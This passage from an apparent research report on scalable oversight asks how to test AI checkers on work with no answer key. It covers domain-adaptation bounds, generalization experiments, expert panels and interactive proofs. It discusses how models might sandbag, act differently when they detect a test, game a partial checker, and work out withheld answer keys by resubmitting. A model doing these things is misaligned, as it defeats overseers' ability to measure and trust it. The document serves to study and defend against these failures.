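Defenders of the transfer plan can reply that many fatal flaws are ordinary errors of logic, arithmetic or code. SPOT gives them some support, since most of the errors that led to retractions were in equations or proofs. The conference pilots also give them some support. One author told Jayaram and colleagues that the Paper Assistant Tool had found "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages. About 12% of the STOC authors who responded, and 35% at ICML, said the tool had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix.

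SPOT includes only errors that a reader could identify from the paper itself, so it can't establish what share of all fatal flaws are ordinary errors. But the reply doesn't depend on a precise share. If the congestion memo contained a multiplication error and the charge would raise $22.5 million instead of $225 million, officials would want to know before they debated anything else. Finding one serious mistake can justify sending the whole argument back, even if the checker can't assess any of the remaining steps.

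The checker's approval is worth less, and can do harm if people read too much into it. Suppose reviewers receive 100 flawed safety arguments, of which 40 contain an ordinary error and 60 an error of judgement. Careful reviewers working alone catch half of each kind, or 50 in total. If a checker first catches 36 of the 40 ordinary errors and the reviewers still catch half of the remaining 64 flawed arguments, the total rises to 68. But if the checker's approval leads the reviewers to skim, so that they catch only a fifth of those 64, the total falls to about 49, slightly fewer than they would have caught without the checker.

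Writers, whether people or models in training, can also adapt to a partial checker. The memo's author could avoid any objection to step 3 by writing that a charge would cut traffic "considerably", which leaves no multiplication to check. The memo would score better but be less useful to the officials who read it.

A single score makes both problems more likely, because it does not distinguish a step the checker judged sound from one it could not judge. Developers could have the checker mark each part of a step as correct, wrong or not assessed. For the safety argument, it would mark the calculations in steps 2, 4 and 5 as correct, and the reviewers would know that nobody had yet assessed whether the model behaves the same way outside tests.

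## Testing a checker where no answer key exists

A checker that flags the steps it could not assess may still be wrong about the steps it did assess. Under Premise 5, people must find out how often this happens before they rely on the checker, and they must do so without an answer key.

### Two worlds with the same evidence

In two hypothetical worlds, developers train the same checker on the same mathematics problems and labels. In both, the checker reads the same 1,000 policy memos and gives the same verdicts. In 350 of the memos, the author recommends a policy because it worked in another city, and the checker passes all 350. The worlds differ only in whether those policies would also work in the new city.

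| | World A: the effects carry over | World B: they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts on the 350 memos | 0 | 350 |
| Wrong verdicts on the other 650 | 50 | 50 |
| Error rate | 5% | 40% |

A developer can examine the checker's score in mathematics, its confidence about each memo, its written reasons, its internal activations and its agreement with other checkers. All of these are identical in the two worlds, so any test based on them gives the same result in both. If the test involves chance, it gives each result with the same probability in both, so a test that approves the checker 90% of the time in World A also does so in World B.

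The developer could tell the worlds apart with very few trusted verdicts on memos. Suppose the developer picks 20 memos at random, learns the right answers, and rejects the checker if it got four or more wrong. This rule would mistakenly reject the checker in World A 1.6% of the time and mistakenly accept it in World B equally often. The obstacle is getting 20 correct answers. If the experts who supply them also believe that effects carry over between cities, the checker will appear to have a 5% error rate in both worlds.

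The two worlds need not be equally likely. Someone who has studied many congestion charges may have good reason to think their effects carry over, but the mathematics labels don't contain that knowledge about policy. Indirect tests can also shift the odds. Suppose a developer starts with even odds, and the checker then does well on law questions, a result three times as likely if the checker is good at judging memos as if it is bad. The developer should still assign a 25% chance to World B.

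### What theory can guarantee

Researchers in machine learning call the problem of training on one kind of data and working on another domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a model can do in the new domain:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

Here the source is mathematics and the target is policy memos. The full theorem also has a term for the uncertainty from estimating d on a limited sample, which shrinks as the sample grows.

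The source error is how often the checker is wrong in mathematics, which developers can measure with an answer key.

The divergence, d, measures how much the rate of disagreement between two checking rules can change from mathematics to memos. For any two rules that the checker could have learned, there is a gap between how often they disagree about mathematics and how often they disagree about memos, and ½d is the largest such gap for any pair. For example, a rule that accepts only strict deductions and one that accepts whatever a careful expert would accept might disagree on 1% of algebra solutions and 70% of memos, which would make ½d at least 69%. Estimating d requires samples of both kinds of work but no labels, because we can measure how often two rules disagree without knowing which is right.

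The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error in mathematics and error on memos that any single rule achieves. If λ is large, no available rule works well in both subjects. Since part of λ is an error rate on memos, nobody can calculate it without correct labels for memos.

The proof is short. Call the checker h, and call the rule with the lowest combined error h*.

1. On memos, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The error of h is therefore at most the error of h* plus their rate of disagreement.
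2. By the definition of d, they disagree on memos at most ½d more often than they do in mathematics.
3. In mathematics, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, ½d, and the errors of h* in both subjects, which together are λ.

The bound doesn't solve the problem in the two worlds. Suppose the checker is wrong about 2% of mathematics, and the possible rules include one that matches the checker except that it rejects the 350 memos. That rule and the checker agree on all of mathematics but disagree on 35% of memos, so ½d is at least 35%. The bound is then at least 37% in both worlds, which is little help in World A, where the true error is 5%.

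A narrower set of possible rules could make ½d as small as 3%. In World A, λ would then be at most 7%, the checker's own combined error, and the bound would be at most 12%. In World B, λ would have to be at least 35%, because the bound can't be below the true error of 40%. The developer would have a useful guarantee in World A but could not know that it applied. The wider set is also more realistic, since a large language model can learn an enormous variety of rules.

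Ben-David and colleagues expected the right answers to differ little between domains in practice. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group's email and used for a new user. People receive different email but mostly agree about what counts as spam. Mathematicians and policy analysts may agree much less about what counts as a sound step in an argument.

They also studied the case where a few target labels are available. A developer can then train on a weighted mixture of errors, with weight α on errors in the target subject and 1 − α on errors in the source. The gap between this mixed error and the target error is at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), so the unknown term matters less as the target labels get more weight. Even a small set of well-checked memos could therefore be more useful than another large batch of mathematics.

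### A bound for formally trained verifiers

Rahman and Alsharari (2026) tried to explain in *VeriBound* why FoVer's training on formal logic and proofs helped with some other tasks. Their bound adds the verifier's training error, the error rate of the formal labels, terms for training set size and verifier complexity, and a distance D between the training steps and the test steps. D is 0 if the two kinds of step have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

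When the overlap is slight, D is close to 1, so the upper bound on the verifier's error rate is about 100%. Steps in formal logic and steps in a policy memo barely overlap, so the bound gives no information about how often a verifier trained on logic would be wrong about a memo. More training data would not help, because D does not depend on the amount of data.

The bound is also open to doubt where D is small. Rahman and Alsharari define D using only the steps, not the right answers, and they include nothing like λ. Their formula therefore gives the same limit in World A and World B, and any limit below 40% would be false in World B. Their reported numbers also don't fit the formula. They report a bound of 0.252 for D = 0.30, but the formula adds D to terms that can't be negative, so the bound should be at least 0.30.

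### Training proxies and true tasks

Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem without the mathematics. They distinguish the true task, which is the work people want an AI agent to do, from the training proxy, a related task that is easier to train on. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is being honest, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Learning to predict those results well might teach an agent what drives a model's behaviour, which would help it design new experiments. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the agent will have learned to predict the results of unreliable tests.

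The transfer plan trains the verifier to mark mathematics as a proxy for the true task of judging a memo. These tasks are much less alike than the two honesty tasks, which both concern how models behave.

They see two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could learn enough about generalization to predict an agent's performance on the true task without measuring it, or they could get better at evaluating the true task, perhaps with scalable oversight. Under the second option, the proxy would become a cheaper substitute for evaluations that are already possible. For example, a laboratory that could evaluate memos reliably, but only at great expense, could use those evaluations to test a cheap checker trained on mathematics and then rely on the checker for everyday work.

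They are less worried that an agent's performance may drop when it moves from training to real use, because developers can keep training it on data from real use. That only helps if the new data comes with reliable feedback on the true task.

### Testing on similar changes of subject

Developers who can't measure how well a checker carries over from checkable to uncheckable work can measure how well it carries over between similar pairs of tasks that do have answer keys. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, compare this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. They built 69 pairs of tasks, trained a checker on one task in each pair and tested it on the other. The checker, based on the language model LLaMA-30B, chose which of two responses followed an instruction better.

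Many of the results looked good. A checker trained on Python programming was 84% accurate on questions about US history. One trained on easy visual puzzles was 75% accurate on much harder ones, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who saw only these results might conclude that the checkers had learned to recognize, in general, when a response follows an instruction.

Some of the pairs were designed to test that conclusion. In one, the model was instructed not to do something but told it would receive $100 if it did. Checkers trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions often preferred the response that disobeyed. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction was explicitly to give inaccurate ones. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the checkers had learned to favour responses that resemble what a person might write on the internet. On most tasks, such responses also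 follow the instructions.

The comparison with an untrained model supports this explanation. Without any training as a checker, the model can choose the response to which it assigns the higher probability. The trained checker agreed with that choice more often (70% of the test examples) than it was right (66%).

The study also shows that a good score in the training subject is weak evidence of how well a checker will do in another. On the 15 hardest pairs, the team compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method that searches the model's activations for a direction separating good responses from bad ones. When the training and test tasks were the same, fine-tuning was 94% accurate and the other method 86%. When the tasks differed, both methods' gains over the untrained model were small relative to the accuracy it could reach with training on the test task itself. Fine-tuning's gain was only 4%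 of that accuracy, and the other method's was 12%. Even the other method was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 pairs.

One result is useful for premise 5 because it suggests that developers could learn a lot about how a large checker will generalize by testing a small one. Across the 69 pairs, the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter checker correlated strongly with that of the 30-billion-parameter one (0.95), and even a 3-billion-parameter checker was informative (0.74). But the models were all within a factor of ten in size, and larger models improved only on the ordinary changes of task, not on those designed to expose a wrong rule.

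These are 2023 models, and current ones would probably resist the offer of $100. The experiment still shows that this kind of test can prove a checker has learned the wrong rule for some cases, but can't rule out mistakes nobody thought to look for. To apply the result to policy memos, a developer also has to assume that the shift from mathematics to policy resembles the shifts in the test.

Clymer and colleagues point out that their results are averages, whereas a checker used to train a generator has to work in the worst case.

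### Borrowing an answer key from experts

Experts can easily judge some tasks that non-experts cannot. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the checker on these tasks, with the expert's verdict as the answer key. A developer could ask economists to mark a set of memos for flaws that most officials overlook, then see how many the checker finds. Officials could also judge the memos with and without the checker's help, which would show whether it improves their decisions.

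Comparing a checker's findings with experts' judgments would show whether it can find flaws its users miss. This test assumes that the experts are right, but a panel of physicists in 1880 would have wrongly marked down a checker that doubted the luminiferous aether. It also assumes that flaws nobody has noticed are similar to those that only experts notice.

A checker could also pass by learning what experts tend to say, because its training text contains a lot of expert opinion. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own tasks, since a model can do well on all of them by imitating human judgement. They suggest testing on something models already do better than people, such as predicting the next word of a text, where the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

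Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with the help of AI agents. Because the first team knows where it put the errors, it can count how many the second team missed. The count covers only errors that the first team thought of planting, so it would leave out any mistaken assumption that both teams share.

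### Waiting for the answer

Some questions that have no answer key get one later. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on research that was finished after the agents' training data ends, so that the testers know the outcome but the agent doesn't. The agent then faces the same judgements as the original researchers. The testers would give it the notes, meeting records and code from a project and compare how well it continues the work with how well people do. Weaker models with older training data could be useful here, because more research has been completed since their data ends.

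HAWK, the signature scheme withdrawn in July 2026, could be one test case. A developer could take a checker whose training data ends before then, show it the argument for HAWK's security, and see whether it raises doubts. Nobody could have graded the checker's answer in June, but the attack has since settled whether HAWK is secure.

Testing a checker on questions that are settled later has an advantage over using expert panels, because the answer can come from an experiment or a working attack and can contradict what every expert believed. But the questions that get settled are not a representative sample of all questions. An attack can refute a security claim but nothing can confirm one, so a test set of settled security claims would show how well a checker recognizes failed arguments but little about how often it raises false alarms. The test set would also favour questions that a few months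 of work can resolve, whereas a laboratory most needs help with those that nobody expects to resolve in time.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents predict sets of events that depend on one another. This would test whether the agents can combine related evidence without counting the same assumption more than once, which an overall safety assessment would also require.

### Withholding the key

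Many experiments on transfer use the target subject's answer key, for example to choose a pass mark or decide when to stop training. In a more realistic test, someone outside the team could keep the answer keys for law, medicine and several other subjects. The team would make every decision about the checker without them, predict its error rate in each subject, and only then see the results.

Clymer and colleagues imposed some of these conditions. They allowed a training method to use data only from the original task and to process examples from the new task only one at a time, so it could not use patterns across them. The keyholder should also mark the work only once. If the team can keep submitting new versions for scoring, it can gradually work out the answers, as Claude agents did in the automated weak-to-strong experiments.

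The predictions would be as valuable as the scores. If a team correctly predicted that its checker would do well in medicine and badly in law, and how it would do in a dozen other subjects, the team would have evidence that it understood when its checker transfers. Bowkis and colleagues want this kind of understanding for validating proxies.

A checker that succeeded in all fifteen subjects with answer keys might still fail on policy. Fifteen successes would justify considerable confidence about a sixteenth subject drawn at random from the same pool, but policy is outside that pool because nobody can write an answer key for it. Whatever prevents a key from being written, such as a dependence on values or on events that never happen, may also make the checker fail.

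### Carlsmith's case for studying generalization

Carlsmith argues for studying generalization as a research subject in its own right, starting from two ways to evaluate a piece of work such as a string theory textbook. A reader can examine the book itself, or consider who wrote it and how. People often rely on the process when they can't judge the product. For example, they trust a colleague's work partly because they have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do it well. Similar evidence about an AI system is harder to get.

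For an AI system, evaluating the process largely means learning how its behaviour carries over from work people can evaluate well to work they can't. Some of the evidence would come from looking inside the model and some from studying its behaviour in depth. For example, suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to estimate what would happen if they trained it on both levels and relied on it at level 3.

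Much of this research is ordinary experimental science, which Carlsmith thinks people evaluate fairly well. If AI systems can do it as well as the best human experts, a laboratory could run far more experiments on generalization and use the results to decide how far to trust AI on conceptual work that is hard to evaluate. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that existing tests cover only a handful of subjects. But it depends on the models not deliberately behaving differently in the experiments, a danger Carlsmith discusses at length.

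A different objection applies even to well-intentioned models. A checker might learn to approve work that looks good to people instead of work that is good. If people can recognize good work at levels 1 and 2, both rules give the same verdicts there, and the checker passes every test. The verdicts differ at level 3, where people can no longer tell the difference between the two kinds of work. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because people would mark those too.

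This objection is weaker in physics, where an experiment can contradict a persuasive answer, so a checker that rewards persuasiveness should lose marks at level 2. It applies fully to judging what a safety experiment implies, because there the marks are themselves human opinions. Researchers can respond by looking for cases where persuasive work is known to be wrong, much as the offer of $100 separated obedience from imitation. But they would need a reliable way to know the work was wrong, which limits them to work that somebody can check.

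### Turning questions into programs

Developers can also try to give the checker less uncheckable work. *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a 2026 plan from the AI research laboratory Transluce, proposes turning questions about a model into programs that anyone can run.

One of the examples concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse than one could. To test for it, a program would:

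1. have a language model write 20 tasks that fit a description, such as moderately difficult coding problems;
2. give each task to the model under study twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without;
3. have another model rate the skill of each answer from 0 to 10;
4. report whether the average rating was more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

If the answers averaged 7.4 without the label and 5.6 with it, the gap would be 1.8 and the program would return "True". Transluce would then train an oversight model on records from about 100,000 such programs, each run on about 10,000 different inputs. Given the program and the result "True", the oversight model would learn to suggest which kinds of task produce a gap that large. People could check any suggestion by running the program again.

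Training labels that come from running code are attractive because they are always right about what the code did, but they can still be wrong about whether a model is sandbagging. A gap in ratings between answers given with and without a test label might appear because the label distracts the model, or because the rating model scores cautious answers lower. A model that recognizes tests from subtler clues would sandbag both times and show no gap. Transluce would have people rate whether each program captures the question they asked, but that judgement also has no answer key.

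The central hypothesis covers only well-defined questions, and the plan has no experimental results yet, but the method could help with parts of the safety argument in the previous section. For example, the claim that the model behaves the same way with and without signs that it is being tested could be written as a program, and reviewers could argue about whether the signs were well chosen. The method would help less with the congestion charge, because a program can't repeatedly rerun a city under different conditions as it can a language model.

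### Interactive proofs

Some work is uncheckable only because it involves too many human judgements. In an interactive proof, an untrusted system answers a much weaker verifier's questions to convince it that a result is correct. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) adapt this idea to calculations that draw on human judgement. Their method needs only one AI model, which may be dishonest. Debate between two models can also handle such calculations, but it relies on one of them being truthful.

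Suppose an AI system reports that most of 10,000 comments on a proposed law are favourable, and settling each comment takes a person's judgement. The protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The prover writes down an answer for every comment and sends a short digital fingerprint of the list, so that it can't change the answers later.
2. It proves mathematically that the answers on the list lead to the reported result.
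3. The verifier picks some comments at random, and people judge them and compare their answers with the list.

This works if the result is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the answers would not change it. Suppose changing up to 5% of the answers could not reverse the true result. A false report then requires more than 5% of the listed answers to be wrong, and 40 random checks will find at least one wrong answer about 87% of the time. With 120 checks, the chance rises to 99.8%, and people would still judge only 120 comments instead of 10,000.

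No such shortcut exists for all calculations. If a single wrong answer can change the result, the verifier may have to check every answer. Chen and colleagues suggest making results more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This works for counting opinions but not for one of their motivating examples, a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. With 1,000 passages and five reviewers for each, changing three of the 5,000 answers could change the result from sound to faulty. A safety argument that needs every step to hold has the same weakness.

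Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make the method more efficient by having the verifier return the prover to a saved state before each question, which is possible because developers control the machine the AI runs on. The prover then can't adjust its answer to fit what the verifier asked elsewhere. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, a simple image classifier stood in for the human judge. To check a majority vote over as many as 67 million partial views of an image, the verifier needed to consult the classifier only about 76 times.

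The classifier was right about just 59.4% of such views. This didn't affect the demonstration, because the proof concerned how the classifier would vote, not which digit was in the image. Similarly, a proof built on people's judgements of a memo would establish the combined result of those judgements. If everyone who judged the memo shared a mistaken belief about other cities, the proof would succeed but the conclusion would still be wrong.

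Both methods also require someone to specify the calculation in advance, including which judgements it needs and how to combine them. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do about "tasks that we don't know how to do", for which the verifier has no such specification. One current example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one.
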